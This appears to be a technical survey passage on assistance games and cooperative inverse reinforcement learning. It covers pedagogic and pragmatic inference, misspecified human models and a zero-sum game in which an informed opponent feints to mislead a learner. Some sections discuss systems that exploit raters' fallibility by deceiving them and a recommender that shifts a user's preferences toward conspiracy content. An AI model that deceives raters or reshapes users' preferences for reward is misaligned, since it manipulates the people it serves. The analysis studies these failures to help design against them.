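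| | Helper goes the way she stepped | Helper goes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| **She steps towards the prize** | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| **She steps away from the prize** | 0 | 1 |

Both 1.2 and 1 are equilibria. As with the coffee and the tea, a shared reward doesn't guarantee that the players settle on the better one. Most people would point towards the prize without thinking, but a more complex game can have many codes, none of which stands out.

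### One planner in place of two

Finding the best pair of policies for two players who know different things is usually extremely hard, and the known methods for the general problem can take doubly exponential time. The assistance game is easier because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this by imagining a coordinator that sees everything the robot sees. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that lists what to do for each possible θ. The person takes the action listed for her own θ, and the coordinator updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. The coordinator is a single agent in a partially observable decision process with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, each combining a state of the world with a value of θ.

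In the prize game, the coordinator can give the person one of four rules. "Step towards the prize" leads to a total reward of 1.2, and "step away" leads to 1. "Always step left" and "always step right" earn 0.1 on average from the step and give the helper no information, so they lead to 0.6. The coordinator therefore picks "step towards the prize".

The kitchen has 25 pairs of positions and two possible favourite drinks, so the coordinator faces only 50 hidden states. The number of instructions grows faster as drinks are added. With three moves and two drinks, the person has 3² = 9 possible rules, and combining these with the robot's three moves gives 27 joint instructions. With ten drinks there would be 177,147. The reduction makes the problem easier to think about and sometimes easier to solve, but large games need approximate methods.

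It also shows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief (and, for the person, on θ), so the players don't need to remember the rest of the history. Laidlaw and colleagues simplify further by letting the person's policy depend only on the state and θ. They credit the 2016 paper with a proof that some optimal human policy has this form, but the policy in that result also depends on the robot's belief. The belief matters because a person has no reason to keep pointing at something the robot has already understood.

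No real coordinator can give a person a rule for every θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes control over both players, which is infeasible in practice, and they leave open how two independent agents would agree on a code. The optimal value is therefore an upper bound, and a real person and robot may fall well short of it. If the designer treats the person's policy as fixed, as Fern and colleagues did, the robot's problem is again a partially observable decision process, but the quality of its solution depends on how accurately the designer has modeled the person's behavior.

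### Why an expert's demonstration is not the best lesson

Many robots learn by watching someone perform a task, on the assumption that she performs it as well as she would alone. That assumption is harmless in the prize game, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give another small game in which it causes harm.

A person wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. It learns nothing more once it starts work, so it does best to maximise the average of the reward functions it still considers possible.

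If θ = 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. Acting as if alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, which is worth 4.1 more to her than the 90 staples. The total is then 51.

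Making one of each gives a total of 51 for every θ, while making two staples gives 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better once θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry it stays better up to 51/92, or about 0.554. A person acting as if alone would make one of each only at exactly 0.5.

This proves that expert demonstrations are not always best, though in this game they are only slightly worse. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total from 69.00 to 69.27. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the practical lesson that experienced users will adapt their demonstrations to the learner, so a designer who assumes that every demonstration is an expert's best effort will build a system with a false model of its users.

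### The 2016 grid experiment

They measured the effect in a navigation task on a grid. Rewards came from either three or ten features, each a smooth bump around a fixed point, and θ set the weight of each bump between −1 and 1. For the first half of each run, a simulated person steered the robot from the middle of the map. The robot then restarted from a random place and chose its own moves to maximise the reward it had inferred. It inferred the reward using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a noisy expert.

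The simulated person used one of two policies. The "expert" simply collected as much reward as possible. The "instructive" one chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) lists how much of each feature the path collects, and φ_θ is the average the robot would expect from a demonstrator with the true θ. The first term is the path's reward, the second penalises a misleading demonstration, and η sets the balance between them. In the paper's example, the expert went straight to the highest peak and stayed there, so the robot learned where that peak was and little else. The instructive demonstrator visited both high areas, and the robot inferred a map much closer to the true one.

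Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran both policies on the same 500 random values of θ for each number of features. Their main measure was regret, the value the robot lost by optimising its inferred reward instead of the true one. They also measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and between the behaviours those rewards implied. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 in each case). On the two secondary measures, the advantage was larger with three features than with ten, which they take as a sign that three weights are easier to teach than ten.

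These statistics show that the advantage was consistent, but not how large it was. No human took part, and the simulated teacher was tuned to the robot's algorithm, so the experiment measures how much a very well-informed teacher could gain.

A follow-up varied how reliable the robot assumed the person to be, which β represented in the kitchen example. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfection also does badly, because many rewards have the same best path and the teacher cannot use small detours to show the robot which reward is correct.

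### Learning the reward first, or while helping

In all of these examples the helper finishes learning before it acts, so a designer could build one module to work out what the person wants and another to do it. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, calls this design *reward learning* in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. A 2020 paper of which he is first author compares it with *assistance*, in which one module does both jobs. Both designs can represent uncertainty, since the first module of a reward learner can pass on a probability distribution instead of a single guess. Shah and his co-authors showed that the two are equivalent if all the communication comes before all the action, so a reward learner would also get 1.2 in the prize game.

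Reward learning and assistance differ once learning and acting can overlap. In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. A reward learner has to guess the filling or wait, because the module that chooses its actions can't plan around future answers. An assistive robot can make the crust, which is the same for all three pies, ask Alice when she comes home, and then add the filling. Laidlaw and colleagues observe something similar in their building game, where a helper can dig the foundation of a house while knowing very little about it, but needs specific information to add the decorations.

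Such a helper can also decide whether a question is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the assistance game to conversation by penalising wrong actions and the time the user spends reading questions and writing answers. Suppose the helper in the prize game can ask where the prize is, but asking lowers the reward by 0.2. If it has seen her step, the answer can't change what it does, so it shouldn't ask. If it missed the step, the answer raises its chance of picking the right side from 0.5 to 1, so it should ask. If it is already 90 per cent sure, the answer raises that chance by only 0.1, so it shouldn't ask, even though it might be wrong.

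Uncertainty that will clear up later is also a reason to keep options open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a helper that learns the true reward at a known time t and can find out nothing before then. Its expected return has two parts:

expected reward before t + γᵗ × (average, over the possible θ, of the best return obtainable from the state at time t)

The second part is essentially POWER, so the helper does well to reach time t in a state from which it could still serve many different preferences. Suppose a robot is tidying a flat and finds a box of old letters. Throwing them out is worth 1 if the owner doesn't want them and −1 if she does, and the probability that she wants them is 0.2. Throwing them out now has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so a reward learner whose learning phase is over does so. If the owner will return one step later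 and say what she wants, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, where 0.9 is the discount factor. With these rewards and this discount factor, the helper should wait whenever the probability that she wants the letters is above 1/11.

Laidlaw and colleagues draw a similar contrast with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. Raters can be fooled, which rewards deception, and a method that scores one reply at a time discourages clarifying questions. Within an assistance game, the payoff depends on the true θ and not on anyone's approval, so deceiving the human earns nothing by itself. A designer who trains the helper in simulation can draw θ at random and compute the true reward from it, but cannot observe a real person's θ, so the argument depends on trusting the simulation instead of the ratings. Shah adds that how a system learns is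 separate from what it ends up doing, so human feedback could also train a system that behaves as an assistant in his sense.

### When the true preference is missing from the prior

The Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* summarises an interview in which Hadfield-Menell presents the game as a definition of what it would mean for a person and a machine to be rational together, and grants that it departs from reality in some clear ways. One departure that matters a great deal to anyone building a helper is that the prior has to include the true θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability, so a θ that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the person does.

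Suppose the kitchen robot considers only coffee and tea, while the person wants water from a jug that stands beside the coffee. For three mornings it watches her step to the left, and the probability it assigns to her wanting coffee rises to 0.85, then 0.97, then 0.99. Another question is then worth almost nothing to the robot, so it stops asking when it is most confident in the wrong answer. All the good behaviour described above (asking, waiting, keeping the letters) came from uncertainty *within* Θ, so it does not protect her if Θ leaves out what she wants.

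Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves a version of this for a robot that receives orders. To do better than the person's orders, the robot must sometimes deviate from them. If its model of her preferences lacks something she cares about, it keeps taking worse actions than it could, with positive probability, forever. He also gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of her preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. These losses arise because resources are shared, so a machine can always get a little more of what the description includes by giving up what it omits.

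A bigger Θ helps only if it includes the kind of preference the person has. Laidlaw and colleagues used more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, up from fewer than 20 in earlier work, which answers the complaint that assistance games only suit toy problems. But every one of their goals is a finished arrangement of blocks. Adding more arrangements would not capture the preference of a player who would like to build the roof herself. Hadfield-Menell points to two other remedies, at least in theory: revising the machine's incentives as it goes along, and limiting its impact on the world. Both assume that the description of the person's goals will always be incomplete, which seems the safer assumption.

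### When the preference is not settled

The 2016 definition also assumes that the person knows θ and that θ doesn't change. The first assumption fails whenever she is still finding out what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person with a bandit task, a row of slot machines whose payouts she has to learn by playing. The paper warns that methods that assume her choices are noisily optimal can fail here. Her early choices are partly experiments, and a robot that reads them as preferences will misjudge what she likes.

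In the prize game, let q be the probability that she is right about where the prize is. Following her step yields 1.2q, and ignoring it yields 0.2q + 0.5. At q = 0.7 these are 0.84 and 0.64, so following a fallible guide is still better, but the advantage disappears at q = 0.5. She can do better if she uses her choices purely to signal what she has seen so far. Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows that in the bandit task such signalling can make the pair learn as well as possible, but can also do arbitrarily badly if the robot interprets the signals using a different code from hers.

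The formalism can accommodate preferences that change over time. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the two players meet for many rounds, and θ may differ in each. The paper measures success by assistance regret, which scores the person and the assistant jointly. It also proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn in the adaptive setting, which in this kind of theory usually means that the changes may depend on what the players have already done.

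This case is difficult for a helper because its own actions may change her preference. Suppose tea arrives on the first step, while coffee still takes two. A coffee drinker who gets her coffee has a return of 0.9. If the robot could turn her into a tea drinker and serve her tea, the return would be 1 by her new preference and 0.5 by her old one. A robot that maximises return by her new preference therefore has a reason to change her taste, but one that uses her old preference will keep opening the coffee cupboard even if she has gone off coffee without its influence. The shared reward doesn't determine which preference to use, so the designer has to choose.

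## Inferring preferences from how a person behaves

To update its belief about θ, a helper needs to know how likely each of the person's actions was under each θ, which depends on why she acted. A *literal* reader assumes she acted as she would have alone, while a *pragmatic* reader assumes she knew the helper was watching and chose her action partly to inform it.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the difference with a robot that may use the pavement and wants to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. Suppose one route over each surface leads to the person's destination, and both are equally short. If the grass is allowed, a person who is simply walking takes either route half the time, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Starting from even odds, a literal robot that sees her on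 the pavement calculates

P(grass allowed | pavement) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 1/3

A pragmatic robot sets the same probability to zero because it assumes the person is teaching, and a teacher would have used the grass if she could. The literal robot's conclusion is too weak if she is in fact teaching, but if she is simply walking, the pragmatic robot concludes too much and may avoid grass that it is allowed to use.

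### Acting so as to be understood

*Pedagogic* behaviour is behaviour chosen partly for what someone else will learn from it. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, use it to solve assistance games. Because a better-informed robot is more useful, the value of a pair of actions, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ), depends on the robot's belief b as well as the state. In their solution,

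1. the person sees the robot's action and chooses hers by the softmax rule, P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ));
2. the robot uses that same rule to update its belief, new b(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ);
3. the robot takes the action with the highest Q, averaged over its belief and the person's likely replies.

These conditions are circular, since Q depends on how the robot will update its belief and the update depends on Q. A *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium* is a solution in which Q and the update are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues find one by working backwards from the end of the task.

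They tested this in a simulated kitchen where the person has a recipe in mind and can't or won't name it. In one run she wants soup but the robot expects salad, and she waits a turn instead of adding spinach. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and it switches to soup. The literal robot does not work this out. With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right one this often:

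| How reliably the person chooses | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

Even a perfectly rational person fails with the literal robot 29 per cent of the time, so her mistakes do not explain every failure. But every cook was simulated, and those paired with the pragmatic robot followed exactly the rule it assumed. There may also be more than one equilibrium, as with the two codes in the prize game. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) adds that this kind of reasoning does not always produce a plan that distinguishes every hypothesis.

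### A ceiling on literal inference

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac in July 2026, shows where a literal robot can get stuck. A person and a robot build one of two shapes, starting with one block stacked on another. The *wide* shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the *tall* shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person adds a block, then the robot adds the last one. The pair gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each incorrect block.

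The analysis uses four models, each of which reasons about the one before:

- H0 is a person who acts as if alone. If she wants the wide shape, she places her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, side and top are equally good, and she picks each half the time.
- R1 is a literal robot, which assumes that the person is H0.
- H2 is a teaching person, who considers how R1 will respond to her block.
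- R3 is a pragmatic robot, which assumes that the person is H2.

Suppose she wants the wide shape, to which the robot gives a prior probability b. She places her block at the side, and R1 calculates

P(wide | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper bound, because the calculation assumes that she never makes a mistake. At b = 0.2 it equals one third, so R1 still assigns the tall shape twice the probability and puts the last block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, R1 assigns the tall shape a probability of 1 and adds the side block. R1 therefore builds the tall shape whatever she does, as it does for any b below one third. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot *incorrigible* in the short term.

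The posterior has a similar ceiling whenever all the best actions for the true goal are also among the best for another goal. If the true goal has k best actions and the other goal has m, including those k, the posterior probability of the true goal cannot exceed mb / (mb + k(1 − b)), where b is its prior probability. When k = m, this limit equals b, so the robot learns nothing.

The limit applies to a single action, which is all the person has here. One side block doubles the odds on the wide shape, from 1:4 to 1:2, and two more equally informative actions would raise them to 2:1. A literal robot could therefore correct its mistake over a longer task.

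### How a pragmatic reader gets past it

H2 imagines an R1 that usually, but not always, takes the action it thinks best. With b = 0.2 and β = 1, this imagined R1 has a 0.34 probability of following a side block with another side block, and a 0.12 probability of following a top block with another top block. H2's expected rewards are then as follows.

| | She places her block at the side | She places her block on top |
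|---|---|---|
| **She wants the wide shape** | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| **She wants the tall shape** | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to build upwards, because that removes R1's uncertainty. R3 accounts for this, so when she places a side block, it infers that she wants the wide shape and adds another side block. The ceiling no longer applies, provided that she reliably picks the better option. R3's belief in the wide shape reaches only 0.31 if her own β is 1, but 0.71 at β = 5 and 0.95 at β = 10.

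The result also depends on imagining an unreliable R1. If R1 never deviated from its best guess, it would build the tall shape after either move, and a person who wanted the wide one would have no reason to prefer the side. If the imagined R1 has β = 10, her two options differ by only about 0.0025 points, and her own β would have to exceed 545 for R3's belief to pass one half. People probably don't calculate this finely. Lazarski and Fisac also describe the code as a *focal point*, an option that people settle on because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting. That seems a more likely reason for people to use the code, though nobody has tested whether they do.

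The proof that one round of this reasoning is enough applies to *action-separable* games, which meet two conditions. Each goal must have signalling actions that it shares with no other goal, and the pair must be able to signal the goal and still get as much reward as if the robot had known it from the start. In these games, fully rational H2 and R3 already form an optimal equilibrium, so further levels of reasoning add nothing. The accompanying algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks both conditions and returns the actions that signal each goal. Its running time grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

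The first condition requires the person to have at least as many actions as there are goals, so someone with two actions can't show which of three recipes they want in one step. The paperclip game fails both conditions, because θ has infinitely many values and a clearer demonstration could reduce the person's reward by 0.02. Lazarski and Fisac leave open what happens when one action signals several goals.

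### When the person is not teaching

Milli and Dragan argue for the literal reader. Writing U(H, R) for the expected payoff of a person and a robot, and using the same four labels, they prove that in any common-payoff game

U(H2, R3) ≥ U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H0, R1) ≥ U(H0, R3)

The proof has three steps: R3 is the best response to H2, H2 does at least as well with R1 as H0 does, and R1 is the best response to H0. A pragmatic robot (R3) paired with a person who isn't teaching (H0) therefore does worst of the four pairs, or ties for worst.

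The block task follows this ranking. If 20 per cent of people want the wide shape, and everyone reasons without error, the robot completes the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Person acts as if alone** | 80% | 60% |
| **Person teaches** | 80% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot infers the wrong preference for everyone who wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side. It does better on average only if more than half of people teach. If only 1 per cent of people wanted the wide shape, about 98 per cent would have to teach for it to do better.

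Milli and Dragan also tested both readings on recordings of sixty people recruited online. Each person walked through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours, where each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points. Some people earned a bonus only for their own walk. The others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would be added to their bonus. The robots had to infer which colours were safe. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

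The pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal robot with simulated teachers, so its failure to outperform the literal robot with real teachers came from the difference between the model and real people. The teaching model fitted only 70 per cent of the real teachers better than the literal model did. Simulating that mix of teachers cut the pragmatic robot's accuracy by ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, and barely affected the literal robot. The mix explains only part of the result, because the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in this simulation.

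Giving the pragmatic robot a mixed model that predicted people's steps better did not help either. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can be better than another at predicting actions from goals but worse at inferring goals from actions. In their nine-observation example, one model gives the observed actions four times the probability that the other does. But when both are used to infer goals from those actions, the first gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, and the second gives them 0.148. Designers should therefore test how well a human model infers goals as well as how well it predicts behaviour.

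### Responsiveness against accuracy

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, and so gives her more control, whether or not its model of her is accurate. The block task supports this in one respect. A person can get every shape from R3 by choosing the right move, but no move produces the wide shape with R1. Someone who gets the wrong shape from R3 can learn to build upwards next time.

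However, the person benefits only if she discovers the code, and until then she may do worse than with R1. No human took part in the study, so it doesn't show how quickly people would learn the code. The robot also has to place a block even when it is unsure, whereas a real helper could ask.

The trap also depends on where the robot placed the second block. Lazarski and Fisac treat that position as arbitrary, because both shapes need a block on top of the first and one beside it. If the robot had put its block at the side, the tall shape would have needed two more blocks on top, and the wide shape would have needed one on top and one at the side. A person who wanted the wide shape could then have placed a side block, which nobody who wanted the tall shape would do, and R1 would have inferred her goal correctly. At b = 0.2, people who acted as if they were alone would have got the right shape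 90 per cent of the time instead of 80. A literal robot that plans further ahead can therefore avoid this trap.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) presents a method in which the robot looks several moves ahead and guides the person towards states where different goals call for different actions. The robot balances the information gained against progress on the task.

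The block task shows that a literal, short-sighted robot can leave a person without control, but not that pragmatic reading is safer for untrained users. For them, a literal robot that can ask or steer seems the better starting point. A designer could add pragmatic reading after confirming that users do teach.

### Biased people and wrong models

People also make systematic errors, which neither reading allows for. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated several biases by changing the Bellman equation, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For example, a short-sighted person discounts the future too steeply, and an optimist overrates the chance of good outcomes. When the robot treated such people as noisily rational, its belief could end up worse than its prior. If a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby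 reward because she overlooked a larger one farther away, this robot concludes that she places little value on the larger one.

A robot that knows how a person is biased can learn more from that person than from a rational one. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, the robot learned almost nothing from a driver who planned seven steps ahead, because that driver behaved in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards, which removed about half of the robot's uncertainty. The robot could often be wrong about the strength of the bias as long as it knew the kind.

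A robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose the coffee tin is empty and a coffee drinker, who knows this, steps towards the tea. A robot that thinks both drinks are available raises its belief that she prefers tea from 0.5 to 0.85. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some of these errors do much more harm than others, and that in the most extreme case the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

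Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a human model has to be. They prove that tiny errors placed exactly where the robot happens to look can ruin the inference. Under a further condition, however,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and c measures how sharply the behaviour distinguishes nearby values of θ. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that a person who already prefers chocolate never switches to vanilla as the reward for chocolate keeps rising. Many simulated biases satisfied it, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that doesn't. Skalse and Abate (2024), however, conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement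 Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. A better human model therefore guarantees a better inference only where a condition like Hong and colleagues' holds.

### People who are still learning or change their minds

As in the bandit task, a person may still be learning what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) first assumes only that her average loss from imperfect choices shrinks to zero. If she faces the same choice repeatedly, with no changing state, an observer can then find her best option by copying her last choice. If her total loss after T choices is at most f(T), the observer's is at most 1 + f(T). No method is guaranteed to recover *how much* better that option is, because someone who has settled on coffee may never reveal whether she likes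 it slightly or much more than tea. A helper needs this information to decide, for example, whether the slow switch that unlocks both cupboards is worth the delay.

An observer can recover the sizes of the rewards if her choices settle into the softmax pattern and both β and the total of the rewards are known. If she takes coffee on 73 per cent of mornings and β = 10, coffee is worth ln(0.73/0.27)/10 ≈ 0.1 more to her than tea. The observer can calculate this difference because she sometimes chooses tea. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture how close an observer can get to her eventual pattern of choices, but they leave the conjecture open for this kind of learner.

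When a person reverses a choice, the softmax model with a fixed θ treats at least one of the two choices as a slip, but the person may have changed her mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases within and across sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often in harder cases. Some appeared to simplify their reasoning over time, while others varied more randomly. A helper may need to ask people for their reasons, because choices alone don't show which changes it should follow.

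The helper may also cause the person's preferences to change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a *Dynamic Reward MDP*, in which the helper's action affects the next θ as well as the next state. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. Seeing it changes his preferences, and the system then gains 100 points for each later one. A system that maximizes his total reward, scoring each step by his preferences at the time, will change his preferences in this way if it plans at least three steps ahead. The paper compares eight objectives and finds a flaw in each.

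| Preferences the helper serves | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | Ignores her earlier objections to being influenced |
| Those she had at the start | Can lock them in, or make her later self unhappy |
| Those she would have had without the helper | Gives up on improving them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
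| Those she has at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often allows little beyond inaction |
| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Makes the helper less capable, and still allows quick influence such as clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set she could come to have, each served at least as well as by inaction | Sometimes allows only inaction |

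The last objective also rules out any policy if another permitted policy does better by some preferences and no worse by the rest. It can still allow too much, as with the robot that could turn a coffee drinker into a tea drinker. If the cupboards stay shut without the robot, serving her coffee and converting her to tea are both better than inaction by her old and her new preferences. Coffee is better by the old preferences and tea by the new ones, so the objective permits both.

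## Learning the objective of an opponent who hides it

Every method in the last two sections assumes that the person either ignores the learner or wants it to understand her. If the learner is trying to keep her from what she wants, she has a reason to mislead it. She can put off walking to the coffee, or take a few steps towards the tea, and a learner that assumes her movements reveal her preference will learn the wrong one.

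### The prize game with the rewards reversed

As before, a prize lies on the left or the right with equal probability, only the person knows where, and a step towards it earns her 0.2. The other agent, here called the guesser, sees her step and picks a side. This time she earns 1 if the guesser picks the *wrong* side, and the guesser receives minus whatever she earns. Her rewards are:

| | Guesser goes the way she stepped | Guesser goes the other way |
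|---|---|---|
| **She steps towards the prize** | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **She steps away from the prize** | 1 | 0 |

No cell is stable, because in each one a player would do better by switching, so both have to randomise. If the guesser follows her step with probability f, a truthful step gives her 0.2 + (1 − f) and a false one gives her f. Both give her 0.6 when f = 0.6. The guesser is indifferent between following and not following only if she is truthful half the time.

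In equilibrium, the opponent is equally likely to step left whether the prize is on the left or the right, so the guesser's belief stays at one half. A guesser that trusts her completely does far worse, because she steps away from the prize every time. The guesser is then always wrong, and she earns 1.

The guesser can't ignore her step either, although it learns nothing from it. If it tossed a coin, she would always step towards the prize and get 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. If it follows her step 60 per cent of the time, stepping towards the prize makes her 0.2 less likely to fool it than stepping away, which cancels the 0.2 she gains.

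Knowing where the prize is gains her nothing. If she didn't know, she would earn 0.1 on average from her step and 0.5 from the guesser's mistakes, which is the same 0.6. To profit from knowing, she would have to step towards the prize more often than away from it, and the guesser would then follow her. If stepping towards the prize earned her 1.5 instead of 0.2, she would do it every time and let the guesser find the prize, because deceiving the guesser can earn her at most 1.

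### The general model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this situation into a general model, the zero-sum counterpart of the assistance game. Their main application is computer security, so they call the informed agent the attacker and the learner the defender. As in the assistance game, both players see the state, only the informed agent knows the fixed θ, and the players share a prior. When the attacker takes action a, the defender takes action d and the state changes from s to s′, the attacker receives R(s, a, d, s′; θ) and the defender receives −R. The players act simultaneously at each stage, and neither sees any rewards during play.

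Because the two players want opposite things, no single planner can instruct both, which rules out the coordinator that made the assistance game tractable. The game is still simpler than one in which each side has secrets, where a player may need beliefs about the other's beliefs about its own beliefs, without end. Here the attacker knows everything the defender knows, so this regress stops.

Let π_A(a | s, θ) be the probability that an attacker with parameter θ takes action a. After seeing a, the belief b becomes

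b′(θ) ∝ π_A(a | s, θ) × b(θ)

This is the same Bayes' rule that a helper uses, but the softmax model of a noisy chooser has gone. In its place stands a strategy that the attacker chose knowing that the defender would learn from it. The value of the game to the attacker then satisfies

v(s, b) = max over π_A, min over π_D, of { E[R(s, a, d, s′; θ)] + γ E[v(s′, b′)] }

where π_D is the defender's strategy for the current stage. An attacker's choice of π_A affects both terms. Going straight for the target raises the immediate reward, but it also moves b′ towards the truth, which usually lowers what the attacker can earn later. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the right-hand side over and over converges to the true value.

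### Why the defender needs a second calculation

The attacker can compute its strategy from this equation, but the defender cannot compute its own, because updating b requires π_A(a | s, θ) for every θ and the defender sees only the attacker's action. The defender could assume that the attacker plays the equilibrium strategy, but the attacker is free to play a different one.

In the prize game, even a correct belief isn't enough. After her step, the guesser correctly believes that the two sides are equally likely. Given that belief, following her, going the other way and tossing a coin look equally good. But only following her with probability 0.6 holds her to 0.6, and the guesser can't work out that probability from a belief of one half.

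The remedy is an auxiliary game, the *dual game*, which Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work in game theory. In it the attacker *chooses* θ instead of receiving it by chance, and collects a bonus ζ(θ) that depends on the choice. The defender keeps track of ζ, a list with one number for each possible θ, in place of a belief. The value of the dual game satisfies

w(s, ζ) = min over π_D and ξ, max over μ, of { E[ζ(θ) + R(s, a, d, s′; θ)] + γ E[w(s′, ξ) − ξ(θ)] }

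Here μ is the attacker's joint choice of θ and a, and ξ is the new list, which the defender sets for each action and next state it might see. π_A does not appear in the equation, so the defender can compute its strategy from what it observes. Rosenberg (1998) had proved that a defender's equilibrium strategy in the dual game is also an equilibrium strategy in the original game.

In the prize game, the list is a running account of what she would have earned so far under each θ (leaving discounting aside). Suppose she steps left. If the prize is on the left, she has already earned 0.2, and if it is on the right, nothing. The guesser now goes left with a probability f that makes her total the same in both cases:

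0.2 + (1 − f) = f

This gives f = 0.6 again, without any assumption about how often she lies.

Both equations range over infinitely many beliefs or lists, so Zhang and colleagues approximate them. Their algorithm stores the values at a finite set of points, interpolates between them, and improves each value by solving a linear program. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) surveys earlier results showing that an informed player with I possible objectives never needs to randomise over more than I actions at a time, and the uninformed player never needs more than I + 1. These limits help to keep such calculations small.

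### The thief's feint

Zhang and colleagues use an example to illustrate the advantage of learning during play. On each of two nights, a thief visits a museum or a gallery, and a guard chooses which building to watch. A visit to the museum is worth θ to the thief and a visit to the gallery is worth 1 − θ, and the guard's presence halves the value. The thief in old records has θ = 1/3 and prefers the gallery, but the present thief has θ = 2/3.

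A guard who relies on the records watches the gallery on both nights, and the thief takes 2/3 from the museum each night, for a total of 4/3. A guard who learns tosses a coin to decide where to watch on the first night, sees the thief go to the museum, concludes that θ is above one half, and watches the museum on the second night. The thief's expected take is then 1/2 on the first night and 1/3 on the second, for a total of 5/6.

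This comparison assumes that the thief does not try to mislead the guard, who would be easy to fool. If the thief goes to the gallery first, he can expect to take only 1/4 that night, but the guard then watches the gallery, and the thief can expect to take another 2/3 from the museum. The total is 11/12, which is more than 5/6, so the two strategies in the example are not an equilibrium.

Suppose θ is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. The guard's equilibrium strategy is then to toss a coin on the first night and, on the second, to watch the place the thief visited with probability 7/8. The thief's expected totals are:

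| Guard | Thief goes to the museum twice | Thief visits the gallery first, then the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the old records | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Trusts what it saw on the first night | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Trusts what it saw with probability 7/8 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

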